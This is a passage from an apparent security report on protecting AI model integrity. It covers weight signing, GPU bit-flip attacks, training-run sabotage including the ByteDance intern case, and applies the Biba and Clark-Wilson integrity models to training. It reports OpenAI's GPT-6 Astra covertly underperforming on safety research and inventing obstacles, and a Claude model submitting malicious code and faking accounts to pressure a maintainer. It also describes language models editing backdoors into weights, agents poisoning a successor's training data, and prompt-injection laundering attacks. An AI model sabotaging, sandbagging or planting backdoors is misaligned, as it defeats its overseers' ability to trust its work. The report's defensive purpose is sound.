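Ordinary software-signing tools are a poor fit for large models because these consist of several files, some of them enormous. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), working with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, released a signing library for models that uses Sigstore, a set of free software-signing tools. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describe the procedure.

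1. The library calculates a hash for each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). It can divide very large files into portions and hash several at once.
2. It lists all the hashes in one document, the manifest. A single signature on the manifest covers the whole collection, so nobody can pass off a mixture of genuine files from different versions as one model.
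3. The training job, or an engineer, proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It then signs the manifest. An intruder can't steal a long-lasting key because there isn't one.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log. The company can watch this log for signatures it didn't expect, which makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model in the company's name.
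5. Before using the model, the recipient checks that the signer is someone they trust and that the signature is valid. They then recalculate the hashes and compare them with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the model fails.

Google recommends checking the model's signature when someone uploads the model to a repository, chooses it for an application, or trains it further. CoSAI adds that the last check should come as close to use as possible, ideally just before software loads the weights from disk into memory.

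If the developer doesn't sign the model until publication, an insider can alter it after training, and the signature will cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication.

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI expects signing to work for datasets too. A developer could also add the system prompt and behaviour specification to the manifest, since they are files.

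### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular person or system signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. CoSAI acknowledges that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, and Google's assurance to users assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

A developer can also sign statements about a model, such as its test scores or training data. The signature shows who made the statement, so users can stop trusting someone who lied, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

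The check also has to run on a machine the attacker doesn't control, because an intruder who has taken over a server could skip the check or make it report success. The SL5 draft requires attestation, which is meant to make this harder.

### Weights that keep changing

During training, developers have no approved file to compare the weights with, because nobody can know the hash of the weights after the next step without computing that step. A developer could repeat the computation from full training records, but that takes much more work than comparing two hashes.

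The developer can still sign each checkpoint when the training job saves it, and check the signature before resuming from it. This would expose a checkpoint swapped in storage, but not a change made in the computer's memory between saves. If a run of 100,000 steps saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 99,900 sets of weights are never signed. If an intruder alters the weights at step 500, the change will be in the checkpoint that the job signs at step 1,000.

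Finished models change for legitimate reasons too. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run faster requires new hashes and a new signature. Staff may start to ignore mismatches if they often see ones caused by a colleague forgetting to sign an update.

### From the disk to the accelerator

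Even for an approved model, the usual check covers the file on disk, while the graphics processor (GPU) runs the model from a copy in its own memory. The server's main processor typically hashes the file and then sends the weights to the GPU. An intruder who alters the weights between these steps gets past the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the main processor can take several minutes, which discourages companies from checking it often. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU that will run them, which they expect to take seconds. But their design needs newer hardware to stop an intruder from tampering with the check, and they list that protection as a future feature.

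A check at loading also reveals nothing about later changes, and a server may run for weeks. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes repeated checks for language models that run on users' own devices. After a set number of tokens, the system copies a few randomly chosen layers of the model into a protected area and looks for a hidden watermark in their weights. If an attacker has altered one of M layers and each check samples k of them, the chance that n checks all miss it is

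(1 − k/M)ⁿ

If one of a model's 80 layers has been altered and each check samples four layers at random, a single check has a 95% chance of missing the change, but the chance that 100 checks all miss it is only 0.6%. This assumes that a check catches any change in a layer it samples. A watermark might survive an edit to only a few weights, but the edited weights would no longer match their original hash.

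Checking the model's answers, as Anthropic's prototype does, could reveal a swap wherever it happened. But a small edit might change the answers only when a particular trigger appears, so a developer who checked a sample of conversations could miss it.

### Whether direct edits are easy to spot

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct edits to weights a lower priority than poisoned data because such edits leave "clear forensic signatures". For example, an attacker who sabotages a model by setting many weights to zero leaves those zeros behind. One who adds random noise makes the model's predictions suddenly worse, so its loss is noticeably higher than the developer recorded at earlier checkpoints. In a separate essay, Banerjee adds that developers may be moving too fast to look for such signs.

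The claim is right about these crude edits, but in recent experiments small, targeted edits planted backdoors with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five language models to plant backdoors by directly editing other models' weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed just six weights in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network then misread every test image that carried the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.99%. Astra also changed 0.02% of the weights in a 500-million-parameter language model that sorts news articles. The trigger again worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.79% to 94.50%.

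Some of the other edits would have been easy to notice. One by DeepSeek's model cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 92% to 69%. None of the other four editors managed to plant the backdoor in the news-sorting model.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to edit a backdoor into the weights of three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The backdoor made them label positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol appeared. It worked on 99.2% of the positive reviews on average, and scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The smallest edit changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. Each attempt cost $1.74 on average, so an attacker who can already write to the weights may not need much money or expertise.

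Liu and colleagues found that standard benchmarks, overall accuracy and perplexity all failed to detect these edits. Overall accuracy can hide an edit that increases one kind of error and reduces another. If an edited model mislabels 30 more positive reviews but 30 fewer negative ones, its overall accuracy stays the same. A tester could detect the shift by counting the two kinds of error separately, but only if they knew which kinds to count.

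These experiments show that a recorded loss curve is a weak defence against a careful edit. A hash is much stronger, because it would expose even the six-weight edit if the developer has a trustworthy original to compare against. The experiments used small models and simple sorting tasks, so they don't show that anyone could edit a secret loyalty into a frontier model.

Investigators can still recognise some kinds of edit without the original weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied methods that change one fact in a model, such as who is chancellor of Germany. They could identify the new answer from the edited weights alone in more than 88% of cases for every model they tested, and in up to 99% for the easiest. Undoing the edit was harder. They restored the original answer in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, an old model, but in only 63% for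 the newer Qwen2.5. They trained their detector on 600 examples of such edits, so it might miss a backdoor made another way.

### Bit flips in memory

An attacker can also change weights in memory without opening the file. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. The file on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches.

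Flipping one bit can greatly change a weight because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, some bits record the number's size as a power of two. Flipping the highest of these bits turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. Flipping a single bit in each of five image-recognition models cut their accuracy by 56% to 80%. A developer that monitors accuracy would soon notice this. The researchers had switched off error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Nvidia recommended turning it on.

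In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that ECC no longer gives enough protection on these cards. On four workstation GPUs with ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, up to 23,500 times as many as in the earlier attack. With ECC on, about once an hour they caused an error that the A6000 couldn't repair, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. Some triple flips corrupted data silently. They also took control of the whole machine, which is more worrying than random damage because an intruder with that much control could change any weight in memory.

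It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim, which is harder if a developer reserves its servers for its own models. Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 also use a different type of memory, which neither study tested.

Planting a backdoor by flipping bits in memory is harder than causing damage, since the attacker must flip particular bits and no others. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *ROBBIN* that earlier demonstrations were unreliable because each memory chip has its own weak cells, and unintended flips can spoil the backdoor. By taking those flips into account, they got backdoors to work close to 90% of the time on three chips, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%. They had to examine each chip first, and they tested only small image models on ordinary computer memory.

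Language models may also be vulnerable to bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single flipped bit can compromise a large language model. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) cites an attack that removed language models' safeguards by flipping bits in GPU memory, but notes that many studies assume an attacker can flip exactly the bit they want. Its own experiments concern the stored results of processing text that many prompts share, such as a system prompt. Hashing the weights in memory wouldn't reveal a change to these results.

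Reloading the weights from a signed file undoes any bit flips, but it also removes the evidence. Roy and colleagues warn that such attacks leave no forensic traces. A developer that wants to find out what happened would have to hash the weights in memory before each reload and keep the hashes and the GPU's error counts on another machine.

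## Sabotage of training runs and research

An attacker could make a rival's next model late, expensive or weak without tampering with the finished weights. They could plant a bug that crashes the training program, change a setting so that the model learns more slowly, or interfere with the data centre's network, power or cooling.

This kind of sabotage doesn't require copying anything, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent it. Signing the weights may not help either, because a bug that makes a run 3% slower can leave the final weights unchanged, and their signature will be valid. The intruder can also restore the original code before the run ends. The only remaining evidence may then be the lost time, which usually has an innocent explanation.

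A bug that weakens the model affects the weights, but the developer has no undamaged copy to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne think that benchmarks and performance monitoring make such damage fairly easy to detect. That is plausible for a model that suddenly gets worse, but less so for a new model, since nobody knows exactly how well it should perform. Banerjee also notes that an attack could harm a model's real-world work without lowering its benchmark scores, and that a developer who noticed a drop might not find the cause.

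Developers can predict a model's final loss from smaller training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes doing this for GPT-4 with runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A final loss much higher than predicted would be a reason to look for a fault. But if the same bug had also affected the small runs, the prediction would be too high and the large run might appear normal.

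RAND's levels set no standard for this kind of sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne also exclude attacks that introduce bugs and inefficiencies into training infrastructure, though they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially during an intense AI arms race between the US and China.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known public case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. In an internal notice that November, the company accused the intern of writing and altering code in June and July to attack the training of a team's research project, out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources.

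ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit the internship wages, according to a ruling that Bloomberg saw, as reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the request for an apology, and ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

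In a podcast released that month, Tian admitted using a script to stop or stall one other intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days. Tian called this rough justice, saying the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' jobs, and denied doing it to get more computing power.

Former colleagues published a very different account within a day. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, covers their account. They say the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and hit two projects, the second being a large effort to build a video generator. Several of them signed with their real names, and 凤凰网 found that two were joint first authors on the video project. ByteDance's notice supports a longer period than Tian's ten days, but not the full five months. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published its article.

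The largest claims about the damage are rumours. The South China Morning Post described social media posts alleging that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance denied this and said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. It asked for only about $1.1 million in court, where it had no reason to play down the incident as a company might in public.

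If the colleagues' account is accurate, it shows how long sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck. Training on the video project at first broke down every day or two, but eventually couldn't run for even two or three hours. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked shifts around the clock. Because the faults were intermittent, nobody could be sure that a repair had worked, even when the run recovered. The colleagues say Tian attended the debugging meetings and changed the sabotage to suit what they were checking.

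On 30 July, someone noticed by chance that code on one machine had been altered. Apart from the machine's owner, only Tian had logged in to it. The colleagues say the alterations were in the installed training software. Regular comparison with an approved copy might therefore have exposed them months earlier. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires this comparison only for the software that protects the weights.

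Open destruction is much easier to recognise. In September 2024, an engineer at another Beijing company ran a command that deleted an AI games department's models and training data. Staff traced and stopped the command after more than 17 hours, when it had affected about 89 terabytes. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months for damaging a computer system, and that the sentence became final in June 2026. The company had told the engineer's department it was no longer allowed to use those servers, but the old login still worked.

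### Ordinary faults as cover

Large training runs often break down without sabotage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and about 13% to software bugs.

The interruption rate has to be judged against the size of the cluster. Meta had one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours ÷ 419). At that rate, a run on 1,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every two days. If a run of that size kept failing every two or three hours, its engineers would have good reason to suspect something other than worn-out chips, though the cause could also be new, badly tested software.

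Some faults don't interrupt the run. In silent data corruption, a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021), a paper by Google engineers, reports a few such processor cores per several thousand machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) covers more than a million processors at Alibaba and reports the problem in 3.61 of every 10,000. These figures are for CPUs, and the rate for GPUs may be different.

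Training uses so many chips that even rare faults matter. Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to its 2023 technical report. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, but could count only the cases it noticed.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that had failed production checks. The errors in individual calculations were usually small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and in some cases the loss suddenly jumped. A saboteur who caused an occasional wrong calculation could therefore produce the same symptoms as a bad chip.

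Engineers can distinguish a hardware fault from a planted bug by rerunning the same software on a healthy machine, where only the bug should recur. Google repeated calculations to isolate faulty chips when it trained Gemini, and the same method could expose some sabotage. But engineers have to suspect a particular step before they can repeat it, and a bug that rarely appears may not appear the second time.

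### How a small slowdown adds up

Suppose a run on 16,384 GPUs should take 90 days. An intruder plants one bug that makes training 2% slower and another that causes an extra crash each day, which costs an hour of work. The run now takes

90 / (0.98 × 23/24) ≈ 95.8 days

The extra 5.8 days use about 2.3 million GPU-hours, which cost the developer about $4.6 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. If the developer stops training on day 90 instead, the model will have trained on about 6% less data than planned.

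The 2% slowdown might look normal at first, because Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day as the temperature changed. But a constant drop would eventually look odd, because speed should recover when the data centre cools at night.

The extra crashes would be hard to spot on any one day, since Meta already had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day. Over 54 days, they would add 54 to the expected 419. If ordinary crashes happen independently, their total should typically vary by about 20 (the square root of 419), so an excess of 54 would stand out. But this test needs a reliable baseline, and the old crash rate is a poor guide to a new run that may use new chips and code.

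Sabotage can do far more damage if it misleads researchers. For example, a planted bug could make a good training method seem useless in a small experiment. Nothing would crash, but the team would abandon the method, and every later model would lack the improvement it would have brought.

### Why states might sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI. The rival could use a far more capable AI to overpower everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project before anyone knows which will happen.

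Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and to physically attack data centres if those fail. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in it. In their view, the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing towards superintelligence.

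Critics doubt that this would work as deterrence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI development has no point as clear as a nuclear launch at which a rival would have to act. Sabotage might also cause only a short delay if the developer has backups and can restart.

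These objections weaken the claim that mutual sabotage would keep the peace. They are less reassuring for a developer, because a state may try sabotage even if it deters no one, and poor information could make a worried government act earlier. If strong security made a developer very hard to sabotage covertly, a determined rival would be left with more violent options.

Early in 2026, Banerjee and Aarne considered state sabotage unlikely for now because the US and China weren't yet in an urgent race and AI wasn't yet essential to developing weapons, but they expected that to change. States also risk retaliation if their victim identifies them, and may not want to use up rare, undisclosed software flaws to cause a minor delay. Thiergart and colleagues think the incentive will grow as a developer approaches fully automated AI research, because a rival government would then have strong reasons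 either to acquire the models or to stop anyone else from having them.

### Stuxnet as a precedent

The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the US and Israel. As Banerjee describes, Stuxnet altered how the centrifuges ran while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's control systems were isolated from the internet, so the worm probably arrived on removable drives.

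Engineers can't check a training run by eye, so they judge it by its loss curve, speed and error logs, all of which come from software that an intruder might also control. A developer could protect against this by checking some of these readings against separate measurements, for instance by comparing the reported speed with the power the chips use.

The comparison with Stuxnet is also limited because a developer can often resume a damaged run from an earlier checkpoint, whereas a ruined centrifuge has to be replaced. Stuxnet also required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Training systems change constantly, so an attacker without an insider's help might find that their knowledge was out of date. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the difficulty of building a weapon like Stuxnet favours strong states over weak ones.

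Banerjee gives one other example, the CIA's Operation Merlin, which passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that states rarely attempt sabotage. Successful sabotage may never become public, because victims are embarrassed and attackers have no reason to disclose it.

### AI agents that do worse work

AI agents now write much of the code that developers use to train and test models, so an agent could sabotage research just as an employee could. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

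OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when they framed it as research on making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly.

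This is evidence of hidden underperformance, but not of a long-term plan to harm OpenAI. It is still a problem for defenders, because poor work contains no planted file to find, and even a very good model fails at many tasks. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company saw the performance gap only when it compared many similar tasks under different descriptions. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

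Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went further in a July 2026 test, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not have faced the same conditions.

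When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The incident wasn't an attack on a training run, but training depends on public software libraries. If a maintainer accepts malicious code into one, that code can reach every developer who installs the update.

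### Finding planted flaws in research code

In *ASMR-Bench*, Gan, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tested how well reviewers could catch sabotage in research code. They altered the code of nine machine-learning research projects so that it produced substantially different results. Each alteration changed a detail, such as a setting, the training data or the evaluation code, but the overall method still matched the project's paper.

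Language models and people assisted by them both struggled to detect the sabotage. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, the best reviewer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested repair was correct in 42% of cases. Sabotage written by language models was weaker than that written by people, but some of it still went undetected by equally capable models.

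*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (2025), by Ward, van der Weij and colleagues, reports somewhat more encouraging results for planted code. Models that monitored agents at work were good at detecting sabotage attempts. They were worse at detecting deliberate underperformance, which fits OpenAI's later experience with Astra. A monitor that sees an agent make a suspicious change has more evidence than a reviewer who sees only the finished project. Developers should therefore keep full records of their agents' actions as well as the code the agents submit.

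### Tampering with a successor

A model with goals its developer didn't intend might also try to pass them on by altering the next model's training. In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models probably weren't yet capable of this, but would have ample opportunity once they automated AI research, unless developers added safeguards. The SL5 draft leaves specific safeguards to later versions.

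The model could sabotage training through the data, without editing the weights or planting a bug. Developers already train models on text that other models write, and Banerjee warns that a compromised agent could put poisoned examples into that text, which might affect several generations of models. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a reader might see nothing wrong with the examples. Models in those experiments passed on broadly harmful behaviour as well as simple preferences, though a specific, complicated goal may be harder to pass on.

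A developer could require a person to approve agents' changes to training code and data, but agents can produce far more than people can check. A second model could do the first review, preferably one from a different family, because a closely related model might share the agent's goals or miss the same flaws. Re-running part of the training could show whether the recorded code and data produced a checkpoint, but not whether an agent had sabotaged them.

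## The Biba and Clark-Wilson integrity models applied to training

The Biba model of 1977 and the Clark-Wilson model of 1987 are formal sets of rules for protecting integrity. Biba restricts how information of different trustworthiness may mix, while Clark-Wilson restricts who may change important data and how. No published work appears to apply either model to training a language model, so the mappings below are new proposals.

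### Biba's strict rules

Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force. The report divides a computer system into subjects, such as running programs, and objects, such as files, and gives each an integrity level. A file's level depends on how much damage someone could do by altering it, and a program's level depends largely on how trustworthy its user is.

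If I(x) is the integrity level of x, the strict policy lets a subject s read an object o only if

I(o) ≥ I(s)

and change it only if

I(o) ≤ I(s)

Biba's first rule forbids a program from reading anything at a lower integrity level, so a trusted program can't pick up bad data or code. The second forbids writing to a higher level, so an untrusted program can't damage a trusted file directly. The third lets a program call other programs only at its own level or below.

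These rules mirror the Bell-LaPadula rules for secrecy. The secrecy rules began with a mathematical model that Bell and LaPadula built at the same organisation (*Secure Computer Systems*, 1973).

| | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read | Its own level and below | Its own level and above |
| A program may write to | Its own level and above | Its own level and below |
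| Information can flow | Upwards only | Downwards only |

The directions are opposite because a spy tries to move secrets down to where outsiders can read them, while a saboteur tries to move bad data up to where important programs rely on it.

Biba gives the example of a database of roads between US states. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military planners depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements. Open-weight models have the same two requirements, since anyone can read the weights but hardly anyone should be able to change the published copy.

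### Pre-training under the strict rules

Suppose a developer uses four integrity levels: 1 for text from the open web, 2 for purchased data, 3 for data its own staff wrote, and 4 for the models it releases. A training job that writes level-4 weights must be at level 4. It then can't read anything at a lower level, including web text.

If the developer instead ran the job at level 1, the job could read the web but write only level-1 weights, which a level-4 service couldn't load. Either way, the strict rules forbid the normal way of building a frontier model. They would also stop an AI agent running on level-1 weights from editing level-4 training code, as agents now often do.

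### The low-water mark

Biba also describes a more permissive policy, the low-water mark. The system allows a program to read a less trustworthy file but then lowers the program to that file's level:

I′(s) = min(I(s), I(o))

In one version, a file also drops to the level of any less trustworthy program that changes it. A result therefore takes the lowest level among its inputs. For a language model, that gives

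I(model) = min(I(data), I(code), I(starting checkpoint))

If any of the training data is web text at level 1, the model is at level 1, and so are everything it writes and any later model trained on that writing. Fine-tuning on high-integrity data doesn't help, because adding data can't raise the minimum. Reward models and filters are also at level 1 if the developer builds them from a pre-trained language model.

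Biba predicted this outcome for ordinary computers. Careless programs would eventually lower every program and file to the lowest integrity level that any of them had touched, so Biba considered this version unsuitable and recommended the strict policy. In AI training, this would happen even without carelessness, because developers use web text on purpose.

The low-water mark records the least trustworthy information that could have affected a model, whether or not it did. It ignores quantity, so one web page lowers the model's integrity level as far as a trillion pages would. That seems too strict, since 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. However, a developer can't easily rule out the influence of a particular page, because any part of the training data can affect a model's output (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023, *Information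 Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*).

It is less clear how much a model passes on to its successors. Subliminal learning suggests that harmless-looking output can pass a problem to models trained on it. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the low-water mark may exaggerate the risk from full training. Some of the clearest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. A model could also pass on openly poisoned examples, which don't depend on this effect.

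Biba's mildest variant records the lowest integrity level of anything that has touched each file but blocks nothing. Biba thought it might suit organisations with little reason to fear sabotage. For AI training, the lowest level alone would give a developer almost no information, because nearly every model would be at level 1. A full list of each model's sources would be more useful.

### What could justify an upgrade

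Developers release these models and rely on them, so in practice they raise their trust in web-level material. They do this when a filter admits a web page to the training set, and again when a model passes its evaluations. Biba's formulas have no step that raises an integrity level, so developers have to justify these increases some other way.

Biba's ring policy is the closest to what developers do. It drops the rule against reading lower-integrity data and makes each program responsible for validating what it reads, so the protection is only as good as the validation. A fixed rule, such as a minimum page length, is easy to verify but does little to detect poisoned text. A language model used as a filter can judge more, but under the low-water mark it is also at web level, so its approval can't raise anything above that level. People could approve the text, but there is far too much of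 it to read.

Filters also let a page's author influence whether the page passes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of how information flows through AI agents, proposes "robust endorsement", which would prevent untrusted data from triggering an integrity upgrade but doesn't yet have a precise general definition. A web filter seems to fall short of this idea, because an attacker can rewrite a page until it passes.

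Provenance could also justify raising a file's integrity level. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes cryptographic checks on the data, the training software, the model and the test set. A file with a valid signature could be raised to the signer's level. This would work for a dataset from a trusted supplier, but most web pages have no signature, and the signer may have approved poisoned text.

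Another possibility is to require agreement between independent sources. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) lets an AI agent act on untrusted information if two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm it. Copies of the same web page don't count. This suits a specific fact, such as an account number, better than it suits training text, because a poisoned document may teach a model a habit without making any claim to confirm.

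A limited upgrade is easier to defend. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes certificates that let a trusted procedure raise the trust in a piece of data for one stated purpose, up to a fixed maximum, while keeping a record of its origin. A developer could adapt this by certifying filtered web text for pre-training but not for reward models or safety classifiers. The certificate would record that the developer had accepted a risk, not that the text was clean.

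### Integrity labels for AI agents

Researchers have applied Biba's ideas to AI agents, but mainly to the text an agent reads while working, to stop prompt injection through web pages and emails. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) attaches integrity labels to the data in a language-model system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) combines "trusted" and "untrusted" labels with labels for secrecy. *Kairos* (2026) also uses both kinds of label, and treats any mix of trusted and untrusted data as untrusted and any mix of public and sensitive data as sensitive.

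*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains several of these defences in Biba's terms. An agent that reads untrusted text drops to a lower integrity level and can no longer authorise a sensitive action, such as a payment. Only approval through a trusted channel can lift the restriction.

The results are encouraging but limited. Louck studied attackers who "launder" a malicious page, for example by getting the agent to summarise it so that the stored note looks like the agent's own. In tests on eight frontier models, up to 68% of these attacks succeeded against existing defences, but none succeeded against labels fixed to the original source. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of attacks. In their own test on a small open model, one defence cut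 the success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made attack tailored to that defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

Every such scheme depends on correct initial labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that a user may paste untrusted text into a trusted channel, and that one deployed system treats unlabelled data as trusted. A training pipeline should instead give unlabelled files the lowest integrity level.

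Labels are harder to use in training than in an agent, whose software can trace a bank account number to a particular invoice. Training mixes its inputs, so nobody can trace a weight to one page. Tiwari and colleagues keep sources apart by training a separate module of the model on each one, with a performance overhead of 1.9%. They designed this for confidentiality, so that users get answers only from modules they have permission to use. In principle, a bank could use the same design for integrity and switch off the modules trained on web text. The model would then lose whatever only those modules had learned, which for a language model could be most of its ability.

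*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) comes closer to machine-learning data by suggesting, as future work, integrity labels that would let users restrict which documents a model retrieves when it answers. These labels wouldn't cover the text the model was trained on.

The alternative is to leave the model at web level and limit what its output can do. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design not yet built, explicitly adopts Biba's low-water mark for an agent's memory. It assigns the model itself the lowest authority because hidden instructions can steer what the model writes. Only the owner can raise the authority of the model's notes. The same approach could restrict a poisoned model that tries to make a payment or edit training code. It would do less about slanted advice, which Louck also excludes from the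 guarantee.

### The parts of the Clark-Wilson model

David Clark and David Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, started from the way businesses prevent fraud. Their paper prompted a workshop on integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The model has four basic parts:

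| Part | In an accounts office | In a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained data item: data outside the model's protection | An invoice that has just arrived | Web pages, vendor files, user feedback |
| Constrained data item: data the model protects | The ledger | Approved datasets, training code, reward models, checkpoints, test questions and results |
| Transformation procedure: a program approved to change protected data | The program that records a payment | Import, filtering, editing and training programs |
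| Integrity verification procedure: a check that protected data are valid | Balancing the books and counting the stock | Comparing hashes, counting examples, recalculating scores |

Nine rules connect these parts. People certify the first five (C1 to C5), usually by reviewing a program or a list of permissions. The computer system enforces the other four (E1 to E4).

| Rule | Requirement | Does it carry over to training? |
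|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must correctly confirm that protected data are valid | For files and records, but not for a model's behaviour |
| C2 | Approved procedures must turn valid data into valid data | Partly: reviewers can check the code but not what the model will learn |
| C3 | Permissions must separate duties | Yes: different people can write, approve and use a dataset |
| C4 | Each procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did, and nobody may edit the log | Yes |
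| C5 | A procedure that takes in outside data must make it valid or reject it, whatever the input | For file formats, but not for hidden poison |
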